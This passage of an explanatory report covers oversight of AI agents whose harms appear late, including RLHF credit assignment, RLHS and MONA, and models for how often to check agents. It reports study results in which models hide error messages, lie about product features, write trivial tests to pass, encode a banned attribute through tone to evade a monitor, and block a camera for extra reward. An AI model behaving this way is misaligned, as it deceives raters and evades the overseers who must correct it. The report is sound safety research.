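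Sterman noted that managers outside the laboratory have more information, more time and tools to help them decide. But their information is often out of date or contradictory, and they have many other decisions to make. He also pointed out that American industrial production from 1947 to 1987 showed the same pattern as the beer game, with larger swings in raw materials than in consumer goods. This fits the theory, but it does not show that managers neglected their supply lines.

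Sterman argues that people will use a rule like his wherever the best decision is too hard to work out, even in tasks unlike the game. Overseeing an agent through hundreds of steps very probably involves such decisions. But he also found that the same rule can keep one system stable and make another swing, depending on its delays and feedback. If the harms in the earlier example had appeared in the same week as the flawed changes, the overseer could have followed the same rule and stopped at two restrictions.

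## What happens in training when the reward is given before the consequences arrive?

An overseer who restricts a deployed agent too much can loosen the restrictions later. Raters' errors during training are harder to undo, because their judgments shape the model itself and so affect every agent built on it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use raters' comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response a rater would prefer. The AI then produces many new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the usual assumption about how raters choose:

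chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

β (beta) measures how reliably raters pick the better response. If β is 1 and the two responses are equally good, raters split evenly. If A is better by two points, 88% of them choose it. In practice, the values in this formula can only be the ones the rater perceives when making the comparison.

Harm that appears after the rating doesn't affect the score unless the rater predicted it. Harm that appears while the agent is still working affects the score, but training may barely connect it to the step that caused it.

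### How much a distant loss counts

Reinforcement learning normally adjusts an agent to maximise the total reward it can expect from each point onwards. Developers can discount later rewards by multiplying them by a number slightly below one for each step of delay:

present value = γ^(steps of delay) × later reward

Suppose an agent can save one point's worth of effort by skipping a backup, but skipping it loses 100 points later in the run. The discount factor γ (gamma) is 0.99.

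| Steps until the loss | Weight | The loss of 100 counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 37 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.004 |

Training favours skipping the backup if the loss comes more than about 458 steps later. At 500 steps, for example, a gain of 1 outweighs a loss of 0.7. A cut-off horizon is more abrupt, since rewards within it can count in full and rewards beyond it count for nothing. With a cut-off of 400 steps, the lost data would not affect the decision about the backup.

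Developers of language models often avoid discounting by setting γ to 1. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) reports that this is common in RLHF, where the only reward usually comes at the end of the response. But the reward can still fade because of a second setting, λ (lambda), which controls how much training relies on later results and how much on a running estimate of the final score. At a common value of 0.95, the reward shrinks by 5% for every token (a word or part of a word) between it and the text that earned it, so only 0.6% of it reaches a token 100 places back.

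Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the part of the system that estimates the final score and trained that part in advance. Together, these changes raised a model's score on competition mathematics problems from 5.6 to 49.0. *SPPO* (2026) describes setting both γ and λ to 1 as standard for reasoning tasks with a single final reward. *Information-Time Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that performance falls substantially when λ is below 1 and the fading compounds over every token.

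The backup example shows what discounting can do, but many language models train without discounting. Removing the discount helps only with losses that occur before the run ends. If the run ends at step 400 and the data loss comes at step 500, the data loss has no weight in training, whatever the value of γ.

### One score for hundreds of steps

Without discounting, a final score can count in full toward the first step of a run, but it also counts in full toward every other step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem. Agents in training typically take between 10 and more than 100 turns, each made up of a model response and a reply from the environment, and get one score at the end. Some widely used methods apply that score equally to everything the model wrote. If an agent makes one bad tool call on turn 3 and dozens of good ones afterwards, and the run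 gets a low score, these methods penalize all the calls equally.

This is the credit assignment problem that the simulated plant managers faced, and developers have an advantage in solving it because they can compare thousands of completed runs. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed spreading the late reward back over the steps that led to it. They train a network to predict the final score at every point in a run, then reward each step by how much it changed the prediction. An agent that repeats Grigorev's mistake with the state file might produce these figures:

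| Step | Predicted final score | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | – |
| Copies the website's files | 85 | +5 |
| Replaces the state file with an old one | 30 | −55 |
| Tidies the logs | 30 | 0 |
| Deletes the "duplicates" | 0 | −30 |

The latent flaw receives the largest penalty, two steps before any visible damage. The rewards add up to the total change in the predicted score, which drops from 80 to 0. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing rewards within a run does not change which strategy is best, as long as each run's total stays the same. An inaccurate prediction can slow learning or add misleading rewards, but it does not make a bad strategy the best one.

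In one test of RUDDER, an agent on a grid could walk away from a time bomb or defuse it first. Each step towards the bomb brought a small penalty and each step away a small reward, but reaching the bomb gave the agent a 50% chance of a large reward at the end. RUDDER learned to defuse the bomb significantly faster than the other methods, and its advantage grew with the delay. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER finished with a higher score than a standard method on 29 and a lower one on 23, and it helped most in games with long delays. It had trouble with very long sequences, which is a serious limitation for agents that work for days.

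Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models. *TRACE* (2026) gives agents feedback on each turn as well as on the final result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses information from the end of a run to estimate the value of individual steps. *RELACE* (2026) takes an action from a finished run, adds the final outcome to the information the model had at the time, and measures how much this changes the probability the model assigns to that action. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) covers training in simulated businesses where a poor decision may reduce sales weeks later.

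A log may not contain enough information to assign credit correctly, however good the method. Zhang proves that two situations can produce identical logs even though an action helped in one and hurt in the other. Suppose an agent restarts a server whenever it is overloaded and at no other time, every run succeeds, and the log doesn't record the load. Restarting might be essential when the server is overloaded and harmless otherwise, or it might be unnecessary when the server is overloaded and make the run fail otherwise. The logs would be the same either way, so nobody could tell from them whether to reward restarting. Developers could find out by restoring the server to its earlier condition and trying both actions, as investigators do when they replay a failed run.

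Spreading a reward over earlier steps also requires a score that reflects the harm. If the old state file causes no trouble until a week after the final score, the harm won't lower the predicted score at the step that introduced the file, and the agent may be rewarded for all its steps.

### What users approve of before and after

User ratings give some idea of how much the timing matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for conversations that could weaken users' control over their own lives, such as those where Claude confirmed a false belief or wrote a message to a partner that the user sent unchanged.

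Conversations with this potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average in every category of harm studied. Conversations in which people had already acted on the AI's words in ways that were not really their own got a much lower share than average, and people often expressed regret in them. But people who had adopted a false belief with the AI's help still gave more thumbs up than average, apparently because they hadn't realised it was false. A later rating is more informative only if the person giving it has noticed the harm.

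The comparison is between different conversations, so it doesn't show the same people changing their minds. Users also chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer.

High ratings for harmful conversations don't necessarily produce a harmful model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over the user's judgment, and had the reward model choose the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average response, so it didn't amplify the problem, as the high ratings might suggest it would, but it didn't correct it.

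### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues studied a closely related problem, in which the harm has already occurred but the rater can't see it. In their main example, an AI installs software and the rater reads a log of its work. The installation can fail, and the AI can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose a rater would give an AI −5 for a failed installation with a visible error message, −10 for a hidden failure, and 0 for skipping the installation. The hidden failure scores lowest because the user will rely on software that isn't there. When the log contains no error message, the rater can't tell whether the AI hid a failure or skipped the installation.

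| Rater's estimate that a failure was hidden | Average score for a silent log | Score for a visible error | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | −5 | Hiding the error |
| 50% | −5 | −5 | Neither |
| 80% | −8 | −5 | Showing the error |

So a trusting rater rewards the AI for making the outcome worse. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when an AI gets a better rating by increasing how much raters overestimate the result. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so this can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone.

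A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose another installation produces no message when it succeeds, and the rater suspects that the AI skipped it. Training then teaches the AI to write a long, detailed log, even though the rater would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

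"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that when raters' partial view leads RLHF to favour an inferior strategy over the best one, the inferior strategy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that raters are otherwise consistent. Real raters are less consistent, so according to the paper, problems in practice are likely to be at least as bad.

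One remedy is to have the training method account for the rater's limited view, so that a log without error messages is no longer treated as proof that nothing went wrong. In four small tests with a simulated rater, this adjusted method found the best strategy three times, while standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. The adjustment also requires knowing what the rater believes when they see each log, which would be very hard to determine for a real person reading thousands of lines.

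Like a hidden error, harm that hasn't happened yet doesn't appear in the log. A rater who assumes that a log showing no problems means a good result will therefore also reward flaws that haven't caused harm yet.

### Showing raters a simulated future

Foresight feedback is a rating given before the consequences are known, so it depends on the rater's prediction of them. Hindsight feedback is given after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on foresight feedback rewards an AI for making people's predictions too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate.

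They start from the benefit a person gets after talking to an AI, which depends on what the person then does and on how the world really is. They define two ways to estimate it:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the person believes about the world after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what a separate model of the world predicts

Both estimates account for how the conversation affects the person's decisions. But in the foresight value, the conversation also affects the estimate of how those decisions will turn out.

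Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the product doesn't meet the customer's requirement. If it does, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. Buying nothing scores 0. If a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none, buying nothing therefore scores higher than buying any television there.

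| What the AI tells the customer | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No television here has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K | Buys it | 1 | −1 |

If the customer believes the AI, lying raises the foresight value from 0 to 1 and lowers the hindsight value from 0 to −1. The simulation doesn't use the AI's claims to work out what the television can do, so lying about the resolution can't improve the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the AI told the customer, so the AI has no incentive to say something false.

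In one experiment, researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and rated the advice. For each task, the larger model produced 10,000 comparisons for training. With immediate ratings, the shopping adviser's satisfaction scores rose steadily while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. The adviser learned, for example, to claim that two televisions had 8K when neither did. When the larger model was also told whether the product met the customer's requirement, satisfaction and real benefit rose together.

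### The test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping advisers on 200 people recruited online. Each person saw a list of products with hidden features, received a requirement such as 8K resolution, and could ask the adviser about that feature and the price. Half used an adviser trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. After deciding whether to buy, everyone rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

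| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either model. But customers of the RLHF model did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, and were almost three times as likely to regret their decision as customers of the RLHS model. The differences in hindsight rating, benefit and regret were far larger than chance would explain. Immediate ratings tracked the real benefit for the RLHS model (p = 0.0005) but showed no significant link to it for the RLHF model (p = 0.47).

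This is strong evidence that foresight feedback can reward an AI for misleading people and that hindsight can remove that reward, but it is weaker evidence about long-horizon agents. The human study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with answers the researchers had generated in advance. Both trained models were small, and all the ratings used in training came from another AI. Each task ended in one purchase with one simple consequence, and the program already had a record of whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues accept that a single simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold over several stages.

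Outcomes are harder to simulate for agents because their actions change the world, and the simulator has to take those changes into account. It can ignore a salesperson's claims, which don't change what a television can do. If its information about an agent's actions comes from the agent's reports, the agent may be able to influence the simulated outcome by writing misleading ones. A simulator that reads the changed files directly would avoid this, but it would still have to predict what effects those files will have in a month. This is an inference from how the method works, since Liang and colleagues tested advice rather than agents.

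### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose nearly the opposite in *MONA*. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and especially about plans that do this over several steps, each of which may look harmless. Showing the agent's trainers the outcome may not help if the agent has learned to make the outcome look good.

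Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions by adding up present and future rewards. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes the future rewards and replaces them with an overseer's forecast:

ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, given before the overseer sees how the action turns out. A later reward never affects the training of an earlier step, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick that would be rewarded later. It can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step seems useful to the overseer.

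This changes the outcome of the backup example. An overseer who thinks that skipping the backup has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100 points would subtract 5 points immediately, which outweighs the point saved. The penalty is the same whether the loss would come after 50 steps or 5,000. But if the overseer doesn't think of the danger, the agent keeps its point and learns to skip backups.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded it for correct tests, without checking whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the Gemini model learned to write correct but trivial tests, many with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it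 passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones.

In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way never mentioned it but conveyed it through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality, and its decisions did not change when the researchers switched the applicant's nationality.

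The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary training produced this trick 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. Under MONA with perfect approval, those figures were 0% and 99.9%.

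Perfect approval isn't available in practice, so Heath replaced it with approval from models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never blocked the camera, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It failed mostly because it had barely learned the task, having trained for 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original work. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how well imperfect approval would work after full training, and much about imperfect approval is still unknown.

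MONA also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good, and more training wouldn't change this. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because the risks it guards against are still small enough to handle by monitoring agents and correcting the rewards. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. An AI that flatters or misleads a rater in a single answer still gets its reward, which is the failure that RLHS addresses.

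### Human foresight or simulated hindsight?

Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that hindsight feedback will be less safe for future models that are more capable than people. They rank six ways to decide on approval, from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Allows only plans the overseer could carry out |
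| Predicts how useful the action will be | Depends on the overseer's foresight |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may predict a high score without noticing it is undeserved |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a bad plan |
| Has the AI finish the task in a simulator | Gives up most of MONA's protection |
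| Uses the real outcome | Is the same as ordinary training |

RLHS is probably closest to the fourth, since a simulated customer acts on the AI's advice and a rater then sees the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested something similar with the loan applications. They kept MONA's one-step training but based approval of the summary on the decision that a second, unchanging model made after reading it. The summarising model soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because this led the second model to make the decisions that scored best.

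That result shows simulated outcomes can bring reward hacking back, but the loan task's scoring was wrong by design. It counted a decision as correct when it matched the applicant's nationality, so looking at outcomes reinforced the error. In the shopping task, the outcome was whether the customer got what they needed, and hindsight made the AI more honest. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the outcome shown to raters includes the harm they care about.

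MONA is similarly vulnerable to errors in the overseer's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent on the grid could still do well with random errors added to the approval, provided it could plan several steps ahead. But people's errors about delay are systematic. Someone who neglects effects that aren't yet visible will approve too many actions that cause harm later, and training would reinforce the same mistake in run after run. None of MONA's experiments used approvals from people, so they don't show how large this effect would be.

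Simulated hindsight seems more promising for familiar late harms, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, because it doesn't require raters to predict consequences, which they do badly. The case for MONA is stronger when an agent might tamper with the evidence of its own success. Neither method accounts for a harm that both the simulator and the overseer leave out. If nobody had thought of the old state file on Grigorev's laptop, a simulated future would have shown the website running normally, and an overseer would have approved the step that replaced it.

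## How often should an overseer check, and what should trigger a check?

Training won't remove every flaw, so somebody has to check an agent's work once it is in use. Checks take time, and flaws can cost money for as long as they go unnoticed. A simple model shows how to balance the two. It also shows that most of the harm can be impossible to prevent with any checking schedule.

### A model of checking

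Suppose an agent manages a company's cloud servers and each day leaves two more running that it no longer needs. Each of these servers costs $10 a day. The cloud provider's report lists a server as unused after 30 idle days, and an employee who reads the report switches off everything on the list. Reading the report and acting on it costs $90 in employee time.

In general terms, λ (lambda) flaws arrive each day, and each one costs h a day until someone catches it. A flaw becomes visible D days after it arrives. The overseer checks every T days, and each check costs c.

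A flaw stays hidden for D days and then waits for the next check. It may become visible just before a check or just after one, so the wait averages T/2. Each flaw therefore lasts D + T/2 days, which gives:

cost per day = c/T + λh(D + T/2)

Checking less often lowers the first part of the cost and raises the second. The total is lowest when a slightly longer interval would save exactly as much on checks as it adds in waiting, which happens when c/T² = λh/2. Rearranging gives the best interval:

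T = √(2c/λh)

For the forgotten servers, that is √(180/20), or 3 days.

| Days between checks | Cost of checks | Cost of waiting for the next check | Cost of the 30-day delay | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $10 | $600 | $700 |
| 3 | $30 | $30 | $600 | $660 |
| 10 | $9 | $100 | $600 | $709 |
| 30 | $3 | $300 | $600 | $903 |

At any time, about 60 forgotten servers are too recent to appear in the report. These latent flaws cost $600 a day no matter how often the employee reads the report. Checking and waiting together cost only $60 a day at the best interval, and $75 if the employee checks twice or half as often, so the exact interval hardly matters.

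The formula for T does not include D. If servers took 60 days to reach the list, the cost of the delay would double, but the employee should still check every three days. A report that listed servers after 27 days would save $60 a day, as much as making the checks free and continuous. Shortening the delay can therefore matter much more than checking more often.

### When the model would be wrong

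More thorough checks can be worth far more than more frequent ones. The model assumes that a check can't find a flaw before it becomes visible, but suppose an engineer could find every forgotten server, however recent, by tracing what each one is for. The 30-day delay would no longer matter, and this deeper check would be the cheaper choice at any price up to about $10,900. At that price, the engineer should do it every 33 days.

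It also assumes that a flaw does harm at a steady rate from the start, which isn't true of triggered flaws such as Grigorev's old state file. If hidden flaws were all harmless, the $600 would disappear and the checking interval would account for the whole cost. An action can also do all its damage at once. No later check can prevent that loss, although a quick one may still help with recovery.

Real checkers also miss things. If the employee overlooked half of the visible servers at each check, the best interval would fall to about 1.7 days, and checking and waiting would cost $104 a day, which is still small beside the cost of the delay. But these figures hold only if each check is a fresh chance to notice the flaw, and someone who misunderstands the report may overlook the same server every time.

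Finally, the model keeps λ constant, but someone who catches a flaw can often fix its cause. Finding the first forgotten server sooner would then prevent later ones too, so the model probably understates the value of early detection.

### What earlier research says about checking and waiting

Engineers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Thomas Sheridan's *How often supervisor should sample* (1970) gives a procedure for deciding how long the supervisor of a process should wait between checks, assuming the supervisor resets the controls after each one. The procedure uses a Bayesian method to estimate, before each check, how much the new information is likely to improve the next decision.

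Research on factory processes supports the simple model's conclusion that checks should be less frequent when they cost more. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) adds that if the interval between checks is too long, it is better not to start the process. By the same reasoning, a company that can afford to check an agent only rarely may be better off not giving it the job.

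People don't always choose good intervals between checks. In Sheridan and Rouse's *Supervisory sampling and control* (1972), people predicted a randomly varying signal and were penalized for each look at it. They tended to avoid long intervals even when those were best. People can also monitor poorly when they have other work and the machine rarely fails. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* analysed data from a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. People whose automation was consistently and highly reliable used worse monitoring strategies. Overseeing an agent is more like the flight simulation, since people usually do something else while the agent works.

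A good way to deal with delay when operating a remote mechanical arm is to move it, stop, and wait to see the effect before moving it again. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most operators spontaneously adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested this with a more versatile arm. Three students stacked blocks, moved pegs and fitted a plate over a peg while watching video delayed by 3.5 seconds. All of them moved and waited, though nobody had taught them to. They overshot at first, but less with practice. They made large movements when carrying an object and many small ones when lining it up, and their completion time rose in proportion to the number of waits.

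The beer game players, by contrast, kept ordering before their earlier orders arrived. The operators had a short, fixed delay, and the arm stayed roughly where it was while they waited. An overseer could copy the operators by changing one restriction and waiting for its effect before changing another. That would have prevented the excess restrictions in the earlier example, where the agent's flaws surfaced after three weeks.

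But a 30-day delay allows only about 12 such changes a year. The agent also keeps working during the wait and could cause harm unless the overseer pauses it or limits what it can damage.

### How people check agents now

Some people now run far more agent work than they could watch. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users of its coding agent, Codex, had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI model made these estimates, so they are approximate. Inside OpenAI, the top 1% of daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by using several agents at once. If one of these users spent an eight-hour day only checking, each hour of agent work would get at most eight minutes.

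Anthropic's study of agent autonomy suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to the news site The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Interrupting for that reason may be a sensible use of their attention, but it won't catch a latent flaw that looks normal.

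In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model for deciding when an agent should pause and ask its user to check its work. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip. Seven were unhappy with checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

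The model uses the time each of these stages takes and the chance that the agent gets each step right. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. More checkpoints mean more interruptions, but less work to search through and redo after a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues tested the checkpoints on 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the agents made mistakes that the researchers had seen in real agents. Each person did every kind of task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end.

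The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The experiment did not compare the model's checkpoints with other schedules, such as a check every four steps, so the benefit may come more from having checks during the task than from their exact positions.

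These mistakes were visible as soon as someone looked at the right step. The model also assumes that once a user confirms a step, everything before it is correct. That assumption fails when harm appears late. If Grigorev had checked the course platform just after the agent replaced the state file, the platform would have been working normally, and the flawed step would have counted as safe under the model.

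Even visible mistakes are easy to miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, people asked the agent whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those, the agent had guessed the youth ticket price because it couldn't find it. Only three people noticed, and they didn't reach the correct answer either.

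The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished task. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

In the third study, the researchers added an improved list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's log and compared this display with the log alone. People who correctly rejected an answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log alone. But overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the log alone. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They were more confident in these mistakes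 with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. All these differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 people, but it gives no reason to assume that quicker checks are better.

### Checking the method as well as the answer

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish auditing work after an agent finishes, monitoring it while the agent runs, and steering the agent with instructions and limits before it starts.

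In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the lab's automatic test. The researchers found the mistake only when they audited the method. Checking the answer more often would not have revealed it, and the same shortcut could give a badly wrong result with other flies.

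Auditing like this can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe another system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

A monitor can save time by checking for a few signs that the work still makes sense. For example, a biologist in the lab plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is on the wrong video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between programming languages, because some count frames from zero and others from one.

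The researchers also disagreed about how much to steer the agent. It had to guess more of the method when it got few instructions, but very detailed instructions meant the scientists were doing much of its work. These cases show how errors get past a check but don't measure how often that happens.

### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. At the time, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that people were careless, since most requests are probably safe.

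In a controlled test with 1,053 paid software testers, researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. The drop may also overstate how much any one person's attention declined, if people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. Still, a person who misses 19 out of 20 dangerous commands offers little protection, and asking them for more approvals would probably make things worse.

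People also avoid the requests altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes.

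Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may hold their attention better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must come from plans being easier to disagree with, so the difference doesn't show that people find more dangerous mistakes in plans.

People who check less often may lose the skill to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The paper cites signs of this in people who use AI, but much of the evidence comes from tasks such as writing essays. It is still unclear how quickly people who oversee agents lose their skill.

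*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers who see only rare problems may forget what normal work looks like. It recommends that they also review samples of work that no alarm has flagged, including difficult cases.

A company can also test its checkers by planting flaws. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) measures checkers' skill with d′ ("d-prime"), a score for how well someone tells flawed work from sound work, regardless of how readily they raise the alarm. In its example, a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases gives a standard error of about 0.25, and using 400 sound cases reduces it to 0.16. A small team would struggle to run such large tests often, but even a few planted flaws would give checkers immediate feedback, which they rarely get on real harms that appear late.

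Encouraging people to practice is not enough if nobody records whether they do. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged pilots to fly by hand more often, but its auditor found that the agency could not tell how often they did.

### What should trigger a check?

Checking at fixed intervals works well when flaws appear steadily, as with the forgotten servers, but a company wastes effort if it checks a reliable agent as often as an unreliable one. *Monitorology the art of observing the world* (2019) suggests that checks triggered by changes may be more efficient in stable systems, and that the interval between checks can also adapt to the system's state.

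*Cadence* (2026) uses an adaptive schedule for automated inspections of coding agents. Each time an inspection finds that the agent needs only light guidance, the gap before the next one grows by a fixed amount, up to a maximum. If the agent is seriously misbehaving, the gap returns to its starting length.

Checking less often after each clean report makes sense when problems show up quickly, but when harm appears late, the checks could become too infrequent before there is anything to find. Suppose the employee who checks for forgotten servers starts with a three-day interval and adds three days after every clean report. The checks fall on days 3, 9, 18 and 30. All four reports are clean because no server has yet been idle for more than 30 days. The next check is on day 45, so the first forgotten servers stay on the list for about two weeks before anyone sees them. An overseer can avoid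 this by lengthening the interval only after clean reports on work old enough for its flaws to have appeared.

#### Irreversible steps

An irreversible action needs a check before it happens. Claude Code's auto mode partly follows this principle. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can review and undo the edits later. A second AI model examines actions that could do more damage, such as deleting cloud storage or sending data outside the company.

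An overseer who checks only risky actions may still have many to check. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 720 would have needed a person's approval because they went outside the agent's restricted workspace. An automated reviewer rejected only seven of them. Someone reviewing all 720 by hand would see about 100 apparently acceptable requests for every one worth stopping, which would likely lead to approval fatigue.

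Even when asked at the right moment, an overseer may approve a harmful action, as Grigorev did with the "destroy" command. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises putting human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome and asking a short question that names what is at stake. "This will delete the live course database. Continue?" would have been far more useful to Grigorev than the command itself, although the agent or another program would have had to work out the consequence first.

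#### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is an early, measurable sign that predicts later harm. It is useful because it shortens the delay, D. Suppose low network traffic reveals 80% of forgotten servers after five days, while the rest still take 30. The average delay falls from 30 days to ten, which cuts its cost from $600 a day to $200.

False alarms use up some of that saving. If each alarm costs $15 of someone's time, the $400 saved would pay for about 26 alarms a day, but fewer than two of them would be real. The employee might stop taking alarms seriously long before there were 26 a day.

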